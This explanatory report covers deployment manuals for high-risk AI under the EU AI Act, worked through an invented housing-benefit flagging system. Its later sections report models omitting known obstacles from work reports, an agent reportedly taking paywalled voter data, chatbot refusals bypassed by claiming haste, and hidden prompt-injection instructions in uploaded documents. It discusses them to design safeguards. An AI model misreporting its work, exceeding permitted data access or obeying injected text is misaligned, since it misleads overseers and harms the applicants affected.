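The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful refusals that left tenants homeless might qualify, but a few weeks of needless checks probably would not.

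A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. The provider has to make the formal report. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets these outer limits, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---:|
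| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider must report sooner if it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did. It may send an incomplete report and complete it later. If the deadline runs from when the authority learns of the incident, ten days of discussion within the authority could leave the provider only five days to report. The manual therefore needs to list a contact who answers outside office hours. If the authority can't reach the provider, the reporting rules apply to the authority. The regulator has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

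For medical devices, this article requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental-rights duties. Under the 2026 amendment, reports on some systems built on general-purpose models go to the Commission's AI Office.

The European Commission published draft guidance and a report form in September 2025. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents* expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendment postponed Article 26 but not Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter. But both articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so in practice providers will probably have to comply from then.

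After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The provider should therefore save a locked copy of the faulty version before any retraining.

Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months would be too short here. If the fault began in April and the review found it the following March, the logs from April to September would be gone. The authority needs those logs to find every self-employed applicant whose claim an officer reduced or refused after a faulty flag. It should reopen these claims as part of the fix, because correcting the model does not compensate people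 who have already lost money. Eighteen months would be a safer period, provided the authority can justify it under data protection law.

Article 26 sets no conditions for restarting a system, so the manual must set them. The company could run the corrected version for a month on new self-employed applications, with the flags hidden from the officers who decide them. At the old rates, it would raise about 136 flags. Other officers would then check the flagged applications, which would take about 100 hours.

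If the new version works as well as the original did in testing, about 25 flags should be correct. The manual could require at least 18 correct flags. A sound version would fail this test about one time in 20, and the faulty version would almost never pass. The test gives little information about missed errors, so the weekly audit should include extra self-employed claims for the first few months. The head of benefits and the analyst then sign the decision to resume, and the company issues a new version of the manual.

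### Planned updates and new versions

The company intends to retrain the model each April, and Article 13(3)(c) requires it to describe this plan in the instructions. Planning the retraining also affects whether the company will need a new conformity assessment, because a high-risk system needs one after a *substantial modification*. Osborne Clarke's marked-up Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The 2026 amendments did not change this definition.

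A provider could try to avoid new assessments by announcing that it "will retrain the model from time to time", which could describe almost any change. A useful entry sets limits. This one is invented:

> Each April we retrain the model for the new benefit rates. We don't add inputs or change the task. The training data include randomly audited claims as well as flagged ones. Before release, we test the new version on 4,000 of the past year's applications, recalculated at the new rates and decided by officers who cannot see the flags. We release it only if it finds at least 55% of errors and no group's false-flag rate has risen by more than two percentage points. If it fails, the flags stay off until we correct it.

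Health Canada has a similar arrangement for medical devices that use machine learning, called a *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes the intended changes, the procedure for making and testing them, and their likely effects. Health Canada reviews the plan with the licence application. Once it has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying each time. A sepsis model's plan might allow retraining on newer records from adult patients, but extending the model to children would need a new review.

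The Canadian plan has the advantage that a regulator examines the limits before the manufacturer relies on them. The company in the benefits case would normally assess its own system under the EU Act, so possibly nobody outside the company will check whether its planned changes are too broad. An authority can ask to see the test results before it accepts each update.

| Change to the benefits system | New EU assessment? | Change to the manual |
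|---|---|---|
| Yearly retraining within the stated limits | No | New version number, error rates and monitoring baseline |
| Security update that leaves every flag in a fixed test set unchanged | No | An entry in the list of changes |
| Lower flagging threshold | No, if the company assessed that setting; otherwise possibly | New staffing figures and alarm limits |
| Bank-account data as an unplanned new input | Probably | New manual |
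| Retraining for disability benefit | Yes | New manual |

The Commission's planned guidelines on substantial modification may settle some of the doubtful cases. According to the Government of Canada's scope guide, a significant modification requires a new Algorithmic Impact Assessment and may require the department to update its other documents.

Each version of the software needs a matching version of the manual, and the authority should keep the old ones. If an applicant appeals in 2028 against a decision from 2026, the authority has to know which model flagged the claim and what the officer's instructions were at the time. The Canadian Directive helps with the first, because it requires a department that buys proprietary software to obtain every released version and keep it safe. The department can then run the old claim through the old version. An EU authority can require the same in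 its contract, and it should store the manual and the alarm limits with each version.

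## Guidance for general-purpose models and AI agents

The benefits system does one job, so its maker can test it on that job and publish the error rates. A *general-purpose model*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can summarise a tenancy agreement, write software or answer a question about voting. Companies build thousands of products on such models, so no single scope statement covers them all.

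### Why the scope is harder to state

The developer of a general-purpose model often learns what people use it for only after release. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week. In Anthropic's consumer app, about 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. The software company in the benefits case doesn't need such a study because customers can enter only housing-benefit applications into its system.

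An overall error rate is also a poor measure of a model's reliability in any one use. If a third of the answers in those election conversations were wrong, the errors would lower the model's overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Someone therefore has to narrow the model down to a task. Suppose the software company rebuilds its flagging system on a language model from another firm. The work then divides three ways:

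| Who | In the benefits case | What it is best placed to document |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The firm that trained the language model | General capabilities, known weaknesses, banned uses |
| Builder | The software company | The task, users, inputs, error rates and oversight |
| Deployer | The local authority | Local staffing, monitoring results and incidents |

The EU AI Act calls a company that builds a system on another firm's model a *downstream provider*. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) explains that this company is responsible for the finished system's compliance if the system is high-risk. A model developer that sells its own high-risk system has the duties of both a model provider and a system provider.

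The builder is therefore responsible for a component it usually can't inspect. Punzi and colleagues worked with software developers and compliance staff at a bank on a recruitment system in which a language model reads CVs and scores applicants. They warn that if the model's developer supplies too little technical information, the builder may be unable to show that the system complies, and the deployer may struggle to oversee it.

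Their answer is a long list of questions for builders, which they have not yet evaluated empirically. The questions include whether the instructions for use give the name and contact details of the model's developer, and how the builder records its uncertainties about the model. They also suggest that replacing the underlying model with a new version could count as a substantial modification. The software company chose to retrain its old model each April, but another firm may retire a language model at any time. The company should fix the model version in its contract for as long as it can, and repeat its test on 4,000 applications before it switches.

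### What EU law makes model developers pass on

Article 53 of the Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, more than two years before the instructions for high-risk systems become compulsory. Developers whose models were already on the market when Article 53 took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The article requires developers to prepare documentation for regulators, who can ask to see it, and separate documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The builders' version must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enable them to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII lists its minimum contents, which differ considerably from those of instructions for use:

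| Subject | Annex XII: developer to builder | Article 13: provider to deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Tasks the model is meant for, and kinds of system that can include it | The intended purpose of one system |
| Excluded uses | The developer's acceptable use policy | No separate entry |
| Accuracy | No entry | Metrics, tested level and expected level |
| Misuse | No entry beyond the use policy | Foreseeable misuse that may lead to harm |
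| Human oversight | No entry | The oversight measures |
| Data | Type, origin and selection of training and test data, where applicable | Relevant facts about the data, when appropriate |
| Technical details | Architecture, number of parameters, input formats and size limits, tools needed for integration | Computing resources, lifetime and maintenance |

The developer's document has gaps because the developer can't know how often its model will miss a wrong rent figure on a form it has never seen. To write its own instructions, the software company has to measure the error rates and design the oversight itself rather than copy that document.

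A builder can still ask for more than the Annex XII list, because the documentation must enable it to comply with its own duties. It can argue, for example, that it needs to know which languages the developer tested the model in. The developer may reply that this information is a trade secret, which Article 53 also protects. Article 25(4) separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. But a small software company may have to accept a large developer's standard terms.

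The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with Article 53. Its Model Documentation Form marks which entries go to builders and which go only to regulators. Developers that sign agree to answer a builder's request for further necessary information within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

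Developers can use the form to describe intended uses, restricted uses, or both. The recommended length is about 200 words, roughly the length of the scope statement for the benefits system alone. A builder that chooses an open-source model may get even less information, because Article 53 exempts developers of many such models from supplying this documentation.

### What the developers' own documents cover

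OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) is arranged by risk and behaviour, with chapters on robustness, health, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and alignment (whether a model acts as people intend). None of its first ten chapters is about intended use. The chapter on monitorability (how well monitors can detect misbehaviour) is about 27 pages long, compared with about one page for hallucinations.

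That balance may suit readers who worry about the dangers of a powerful new model, but an invented rent figure is a bigger risk for a benefits office. A builder can still use parts of the card, such as its tests of *prompt injection*, in which text that a model reads contains instructions meant to take control of it. An applicant could upload a tenancy agreement with a hidden instruction to report no errors. The software company should test for this and add the result to its failure conditions.

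Usage policies cover excluded uses and human review in more detail. OpenAI's October 2025 policy bans automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas such as housing and essential government services. Anthropic's policy, as revised in September 2025, requires a qualified professional to review output in fields such as law, healthcare and insurance before anyone publishes or acts on it. This requirement applies to consumer products but not to business-to-business services.

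Under OpenAI's rule, the benefits system could not refuse claims on its own. But the rule doesn't define an adequate review, so an officer who spends six minutes on each refusal might satisfy it. Anthropic's exemption might also release a company that sells only to councils, although the people affected would be the same. The builder therefore has to add most of what a deployer needs:

| Subject | From the model's developer | Left to the builder |
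|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Broad kinds of task | One task, with its users, setting and inputs |
| Excluded uses | Uses banned for every customer | Uses that are unsafe or untested in this product |
| Performance | Results on general tests | Error rates on real applications, by group |
| Human review | A requirement to have one in some fields | Who reviews, with what evidence and for how long |

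Developers revise these policies, and a revision could ban a use that the builder's manual permits. The builder should therefore record the date of the version it relied on and check each new one.

### The election test and the developer interface

One model can come with different safeguards in different products, as a dispute before the November 2026 US midterm elections shows. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a study of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, including one in three of Claude's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

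Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used its API, which lets developers' software send requests to a model without going through the consumer app. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's API and web responses and found them similar, so it is unclear whether missing safeguards explain the errors.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic had recently updated Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai, its consumer site, to improve answers to people who ask for voting advice. Builders use the API, so a builder shouldn't assume that its own product gets such an update. Its manual should list each safeguard it relies on and state whether it is in the model, the developer's service or the builder's own software. The builder also has to test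 through the same interface, with the same settings, as its customers. If the local authority tried the language model in a chat app before buying the benefits system, the results may not apply to the product it receives.

NPR ran its own test, in which five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. Telling them that the user was in a hurry got around most of the refusals. The nonprofit's research team calls these "leaky refusals". Four of the five chatbots then gave lists of candidates to a liberal and a conservative test persona. OpenAI objected that the experiment deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. NPR used few prompts, all about races in New York.

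The objection is partly fair as a defence of ChatGPT, but it doesn't help a builder that relies on a model's refusals to enforce an exclusion. Suppose the benefits manual forbids officers to ask whether an applicant is lying. An officer with a long queue really is in a hurry, and may rephrase the question until the model answers. The company should test several rewordings of each excluded request. It would be safer to give officers no free-text box, so the software can only compare figures and show where they differ.

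### The Codex instructions

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reproduces the card's main findings, including that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra "to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". A missing file would be one such obstacle. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

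Those instructions are part of Codex, so a company that uses the same models in another product has to write and test its own. If an engineer at the software company shortens the instructions to save money, the error rates in the manual may no longer hold, even though the model hasn't changed. The version number in the manual should therefore cover the model, the instructions and the tools together.

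The instructions also reduce omissions but don't eliminate them, so a manual shouldn't treat a model's report as proof that it did the work. Suppose the benefits system now reads tenancy agreements but can't open them for 120 of the 4,000 flagged claims, and fails to report this for 30 of those. An officer who reads "no difference found" might dismiss a correct flag. An instruction that prevented 80% of the omissions would still leave six. Ordinary software can record every failed attempt to open a file and show "agreement not read" on the officer's screen, whatever the model writes.

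### What an agent's manual must add

An *AI agent* works towards a goal in several steps and uses tools such as a search engine, a file store or email, without a person choosing each step. The company might sell the authority an agent that prepares flagged claims. It would collect the tenancy agreement and proof of income, compare them with the form, and draft a letter to the applicant if a document is missing. The scope statement for an agent needs to cover its actions as well as its outputs.

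The manual has to state which data the agent is permitted to use, as well as which it can access. *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) reported in October that, according to Anthropic, Claude had obtained the data on its own. State officials gave a milder account in *Claude AI accessed publicly available Georgia voter data, Anthropic confirms* (Compton, 2026), saying that the data were publicly available and that Claude had not entered the voter registration system. Both accounts could be accurate if the data are available to anyone who pays for them. An instruction to use "public information" would not have made clear whether the agent could take the data.

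For the benefits agent, the extra page might contain these invented entries:

| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tools | The agent can read case files and draft letters. It has no access to the web, email or payment software |
| Data | It uses only documents attached to the flagged claim, even if it can open others |
| Approval | An officer approves each letter before it goes out. Only officers can change a claim |
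| Time and money | It stops after ten minutes or 40 steps on one claim, and after £15 of model charges in a day |
| Volume | It drafts no more than 25 letters a day |
| Stopping | Any officer can stop work on a claim. The team leader can withdraw the agent's access to all files |
| Undoing | The system keeps deleted drafts for 30 days. If a wrong letter has gone out, an officer phones the applicant the same day |
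| Record | Software outside the agent logs every file opened, every failure and every draft |

The volume limit leaves room for a busy day, since the system flags about 16 claims a day and many will need no letter. It would also stop an agent that kept drafting the same letter.

An agent should get human approval before taking any action that nobody can reverse. If the agent asked for permission at six steps in each of 16 claims a day, officers would receive 96 requests. At 30 seconds each, these would take 48 minutes, and the officers would probably soon approve them without reading them. If officers instead reviewed only the 16 letters, which are the only output that reaches an applicant, they could spend three minutes on each in the same time.

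A message telling an agent to stop works only if the agent follows it. Withdrawing the agent's login works regardless, but may leave a task half finished, with some letters drafted and others not. The manual should therefore include instructions for the team leader on how to find the last completed step in the log, and which steps an officer should repeat by hand.

The model's developer may also monitor the agent. OpenAI, for example, has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. This helps, but OpenAI cannot know that this agent must not open another tenant's file unless the builder tells it, so the builder and the authority have to enforce their own limits.

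### When linked systems count as one

AI agents often pass their results to other systems, so they can fall under the European Commission's draft rule on linked systems. Under that rule, systems that jointly influence decisions in a high-risk use count as a single "complex" AI system (Jones Day, *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI Act*, 2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the example of AI agents that provide data to a decision-making system.

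Suppose the authority buys one product to extract the rent from tenancy agreements, another to flag applications and a third to recommend what to pay. On its own, the first might be exempt from the high-risk rules, because the Act exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks. Wilson Sonsini gives the example of a system that organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it. But if the extracted rent affects which applications the second product flags and what the authority pays, the three products together would be one high-risk system.

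The rule could reach too far if regulators read "jointly influence" broadly. An email filter that hides an applicant's message affects the decision on their benefit claim, though nobody installed it to assess claims. A sensible limit would be to count only the parts that someone put together for the high-risk purpose.

Classification also doesn't determine who writes the manual for the combined products. If the authority links the products itself and runs the result under its own name, it may be the provider. Before connecting anything, it should decide with the three suppliers whether one of them or the authority itself will write the manual, and name that author in the contracts.

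That author needs to test the three products together. Suppose preparing a claim takes five steps across them, and each step is right 98% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, all five steps will be right in only about 90% of claims, so about 380 of the 4,000 flagged claims a year will contain at least one mistake. Even if each product's manual gave the 98% figure for every step, the officer would not expect a mistake in one claim out of ten.

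### What surveys of agent documentation found

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) suggests that buyers will often have to ask for this information. It examined 67 agents and found that about 70% had some public documentation, but only 19% had a published safety policy and fewer than 10% reported an outside safety evaluation.

Its successor, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covered 30 prominent agents. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about outside testing for 23. For four of the 13 most autonomous agents, it found published safety evaluations of the agent itself. Some agents had no documented way for a user to stop them.

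The two surveys used different methods to select agents, so comparing them doesn't show whether documentation improved. Both also relied mainly on public information, and business customers may receive fuller manuals under their contracts. The second survey describes agents at the end of 2025, and developers have released much more capable models since. A buyer can still use the survey's findings as a list of what to request before signing, starting with the test results for the complete agent and the instructions for stopping it.

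## Judging a finished manual

A manual can cover every subject the law lists and still leave its readers unsure what to do. A reviewer can catch this before anyone signs a contract by reading the manual three times, first to check whether it is complete, then whether each statement is specific enough that someone could violate it, and finally whether the intended reader can act on it.

### The review procedure

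To check completeness, the reviewer takes the Article 13 list and adds what it leaves out: excluded uses with a reason for each, a date and version number, and the conditions for stopping and restarting the system. The reviewer then writes beside each item the page that covers it, or the provider's reason that it does not apply. This check takes little expertise, but a provider can pass it by filling every heading with sentences that commit it to nothing.

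The reviewer therefore tests each sentence by trying to describe an event that would prove it false or show that someone had disobeyed it. The five-day limit on checks is specific enough, because a six-day wait would break it. "Officers should deal with flags promptly" is too vague, because it sets no deadline. A sentence can pass this test and still be useless, so the reviewer also has to know the office well enough to judge whether the figure in it matters.

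Finally, the reviewer gives the page to people who do the job, sets them a few realistic situations and watches what they do. Asking them whether the page is clear isn't enough, because an officer can find a sentence clear and still misread it. Five readers will usually expose a bad sentence. If half of all officers would misread it, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five will. But five readers can't prove that a page is good, because even if they all read it correctly, as many as 45% of officers could plausibly misread it.

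### A flawed page and its correction

Suppose the manual for the benefits system has this page, headed "Using the flags":

> The system is 91% accurate. Staff should review flagged applications as appropriate and should not use a flag as the sole basis for a decision. Results may vary for some applicants. Monitor performance regularly and report any significant deterioration promptly. The customer remains responsible for all decisions.

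A check for completeness finds no version number, no error rates for separate groups, no time limit, nobody to call and no way to turn off the flags. There is also no advice on unflagged applications, which contain 800 errors a year. The individual sentences do little better:

| Sentence | What would break it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "91% accurate" | A lower test result | Software that flagged nothing would score 95% |
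| "Review … as appropriate" | Nothing | A ten-second glance could count as appropriate |
| "Not … the sole basis" | A refusal with no other reason on file | The officer can add that the form looked suspicious |
| "Results may vary" | Nothing | The officer doesn't learn which applicants need extra care |
| "Monitor … regularly" | Nothing | It gives no measure, limit, deadline or post |
| "The customer remains responsible" | Nothing an officer does | It is a contract term, and gives officers no instruction |

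The reviewer then shows the page to five officers, along with a flagged claim from a self-employed decorator whose income changes every month. All five act within the page's instructions, but two write to the applicant at once, two look for a manager who can approve dismissing the flag, and one puts the claim aside for next week.

A corrected version, using figures and rules from elsewhere in the manual, could read:

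> This guidance (version 3.2, April 2026) is for benefits officers. In our tests, seven in ten flags were wrong. For self-employed applicants it was about eight in ten, so look at their income over 12 months before you contact them. The system also missed four in ten applications with an error, so carry out the usual checks whether or not there is a flag. Read the application, the tenancy agreement and the proof of income before you open the reasons for a flag. Refuse or reduce a claim only for an error you have confirmed with a document or with the applicant, and name that error in the decision. You can dismiss a flag without asking a manager. Finish the check within five working days, unless the applicant still has to send a document. After that, the flag lapses and you decide the claim in the ordinary way. If the system raises more than 30 flags in one day, tell the team leader, who can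 switch off the flags for the whole office and will phone the company's support line the same day.

This version is more than three times as long, even though the instruction to monitor performance and its alarm limits are now on the data analyst's page. The sentence about responsibility is now in the contract, where it still can't remove the provider's legal duties. The company has also taken on a risk it avoided before, because if next year's blind review finds that nine in ten flags are wrong, the authority can show that the system no longer performs as the manual states.

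### Two published aids

Templates help mainly with completeness. The TechOps templates, which Lucaj and colleagues published in August 2025, link each section to the AI Act's requirements for technical documentation. The application template covers target users, prohibited uses, limitations, monitoring, incidents and human oversight. A company that completed it would have the information needed for most of a deployment manual.

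Lucaj and colleagues interviewed 15 people, mostly researchers and developers, and revised the templates in three rounds. As realistic examples, they also completed one template each for a dataset of skin tones, a model that outlines people in photographs, and a system that monitors building sites for dangers. According to the model's document, the model works well regardless of gender and skin tone, but its performance differs measurably by body shape. A company that builds a clothing-size tool on the model would know to test the whole tool on people of different shapes.

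Seven of the 15 interviewees worried that templates covering everything would overwhelm someone who had only one task, and eight worried about entering the same information twice. One found it hard to predict inappropriate uses. Lucaj and colleagues responded with examples, which may help, but a developer who has never seen a benefits office will still miss some inappropriate uses. All the interviewees build, manage or study AI, and none was a site supervisor who had to work from the finished document. The interviews therefore provide evidence about filling in the templates, but little about using the result.

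Punzi and colleagues' question list for recruitment systems is narrower and much more detailed. It divides Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the Act into 94 requirements and has 488 questions about them. At 15 minutes each, the questions would take 122 hours to answer.

A vague manual could pass some of these questions. For example, a provider can answer yes when asked whether the instructions cover the characteristics and limitations of the data. Asking which outputs or patterns the provider treats as signs of a risk is stricter, because the answer has to be a list. Anyone adapting the questions to benefits software could improve many of them by replacing "do the instructions cover" with "which sentence in the instructions states".

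| | TechOps templates | Recruitment question list |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Data, models and applications in any sector | Recruitment systems built on another firm's language model |
| Intended users | Everyone who builds or governs the system | Developers and compliance staff |
| Testing so far | 15 interviews and three worked examples | Joint design with one bank and a simplified example |
| Main gaps | Sector-specific needs; a test with deployers' staff | User studies; the rights assessment under Article 27; job applicants' views |

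A small company could assemble its material with the TechOps application template and use the recruitment questions on data, oversight and outside suppliers as a second check. It would still have to show the finished page to officers.

### What audits of real documents have found

Most of the large audits cover model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 cards. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently. They were least likely to complete the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, and a deployer needs the last two most. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) collected cards for the 10,000 most downloaded models and found that most were incomplete and some were barely altered copies of others. A copied card may be worse than none, because it can describe the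 limits of a different model.

In 2025, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that 67% of models on Hugging Face had a model card, with a median length of 238 words. Many of these models are probably experiments that nobody plans to sell, so the figures may understate the documentation that paying customers receive.

*AI Transparency Atlas* looked more closely at 100 model cards. More than 90% described the model's architecture and evaluation measures, about 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses and about 20% covered interpretability (how a person can make sense of the output). The *Atlas* found information about use under 97 different headings across these cards and the documentation of five leading models, so a buyer who searches only for "intended use" could easily conclude that this information is missing.

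These audits mostly measure whether a section exists. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026), which scored machine-readable inventories of models' components and properties, warns that a completed field may contain vague or outdated text. The flawed benefits page would score well on such a measure because it mentions accuracy, oversight, group differences and monitoring. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), which inspected the cards of 500 models by hand, found that complete documentation had only a weak positive correlation with model performance.

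Canada publishes impact assessments that let outsiders examine government documents too, but there have been few. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted 18 in 2024, and World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 that August. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that nearly half concerned the immigration department and warns that people can misread the scores such tools produce.

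The immigration department reported receiving a perfect score on questions about compliance with the Directive (Government of Canada's *CIMM*, 2023). Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, examined one of the department's systems, which sorts visitor-visa applications by risk. They compared its impact assessment and peer review with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The official documents stress transparency and safeguards, but applicants were trying to work out from each other's cases how the department decides. The assessment also largely missed the harm people suffer while they wait.

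A department can publish everything the Directive requires in a form that applicants can't use, so the perfect score is compatible with the confusion. But applicants who post on Reddit may be more dissatisfied than others, and their posts can't show how many applicants had opened the assessment.

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) studied all 409 entries in Canada's first federal AI register, released in November 2025. About 24% did not specify the data a system used. Entries rarely explained what training staff needed, and many did not indicate that the system could be wrong. One entry describes software that checks identity documents "when certain criteria are met", without naming the criteria. A reviewer checking whether each statement is specific enough to be violated would reject that phrase.

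The register was meant to be an inventory, not a set of manuals. The OECD's page describes it as an early version that the government assembled from existing sources to gather feedback. The 409 entries can't be compared directly with the 22 impact assessments, because 44% of the registered systems were still in development and many only help staff with internal work.

### Whether people read the documents and decide differently

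Downloads are one indirect sign of interest. "What's documented in AI?" found that popular models have longer cards. Users may prefer well-documented models, but popular models are also more likely to have teams with time to write. The researchers then added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found that the additions correlated moderately with higher weekly downloads. This is better evidence than comparing popular and unpopular models, but downloads don't show whether users read a model's limits or follow them.

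There is some evidence that filling in a document changes how people think. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), 38 students took on roles such as product manager and completed an impact assessment for an imagined AI system. Questionnaires before and after suggested that the exercise could change their view of the risks. The finding may not apply to a benefits officer, who only reads the finished document. The study also did not test whether a changed view leads to a safer decision.

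Research in companies has also concentrated on authors. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues carried out 107 assessments with people who build recommendation, personalisation and subscription systems at a large online company, to study the difficulties those people face.

None of these studies measured whether documentation reduced harm. The audits describe the documents, the download figures show an association, and the classroom study measured opinions.

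An authority could get closer with a small trial. It would randomly give half its officers the flawed page and half the corrected one, then have them all decide closed claims with false flags. Suppose officers with the flawed page wrongly uphold 30% of those flags. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20% with the corrected page, the trial would need about 290 decisions in each group, or roughly 440 hours in total at 45 minutes each. It would need more decisions if each officer handled many claims, because one officer's decisions tend to be similar. Ten authorities could share the work. The trial would show whether the wording affected the number of wrong decisions on old claims, but it would not measure lost tenancies.

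### Whether documentation mainly protects the provider

Critics argue that manuals become paperwork. The provider writes broad warnings, the deployer files them, and when something goes wrong the provider points to the relevant page. A sentence such as "The customer remains responsible for all decisions" would make this easy. Green similarly worries that human oversight lets suppliers blame the person overseeing the system. "Bureaucratic Silences" makes a related criticism of the Canadian register, warning that it could turn accountability into "performative compliance", where the public can see systems but not challenge them.

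The critics have good evidence that many documents are poor. Developers leave out limitations or copy another model's card, and American police departments made arrests that broke their own written limits on facial recognition. But this does not prove that providers write badly to escape blame, since ignorance and lack of time could produce the same documents. In Lucaj and colleagues' interviews, participants without a legal background were largely unaware of what the AI Act required them to document.

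Defenders reply that without written limits nobody could audit a system against its stated purpose, put limits into a purchase contract or establish who went beyond them. Lucaj and colleagues make the last point, calling the definition of in-scope and out-of-scope uses fundamental to defining liability. If the manual for the benefits system excludes scanned forms and the authority uses them anyway, a court can begin with the authority's departure from the manual. If the company promised that scanned forms would work, the court can begin with that promise.

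For procurement, Punzi and colleagues point to model contract clauses that a European network of public buyers has drafted with the Commission's support. When Punzi and colleagues wrote, the AI Office had not yet published its voluntary terms for agreements between system providers and their suppliers. In Canada, an immigration lawyer has used the published impact assessments, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Participants in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) expected to use an impact assessment report while designing a system, when they could still change it, as well as for compliance before launch.

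This is evidence that people can use documentation, but not that the documentation has made anyone safer. A written limit helps an auditor only if the auditor can examine the system, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors typically have limited access. That is another reason to write access to the logs and test results into the contract.

The critics are more convincing about the documents that exist now, but the defenders are more convincing about what a deployer would lose without any. Much of their disagreement is about wording. While "Results may vary" protects the company whatever happens, "In our tests, seven in ten flags were wrong" gives the authority a figure it can check, and a reason to demand a correction or a refund if the real figure is nine in ten.
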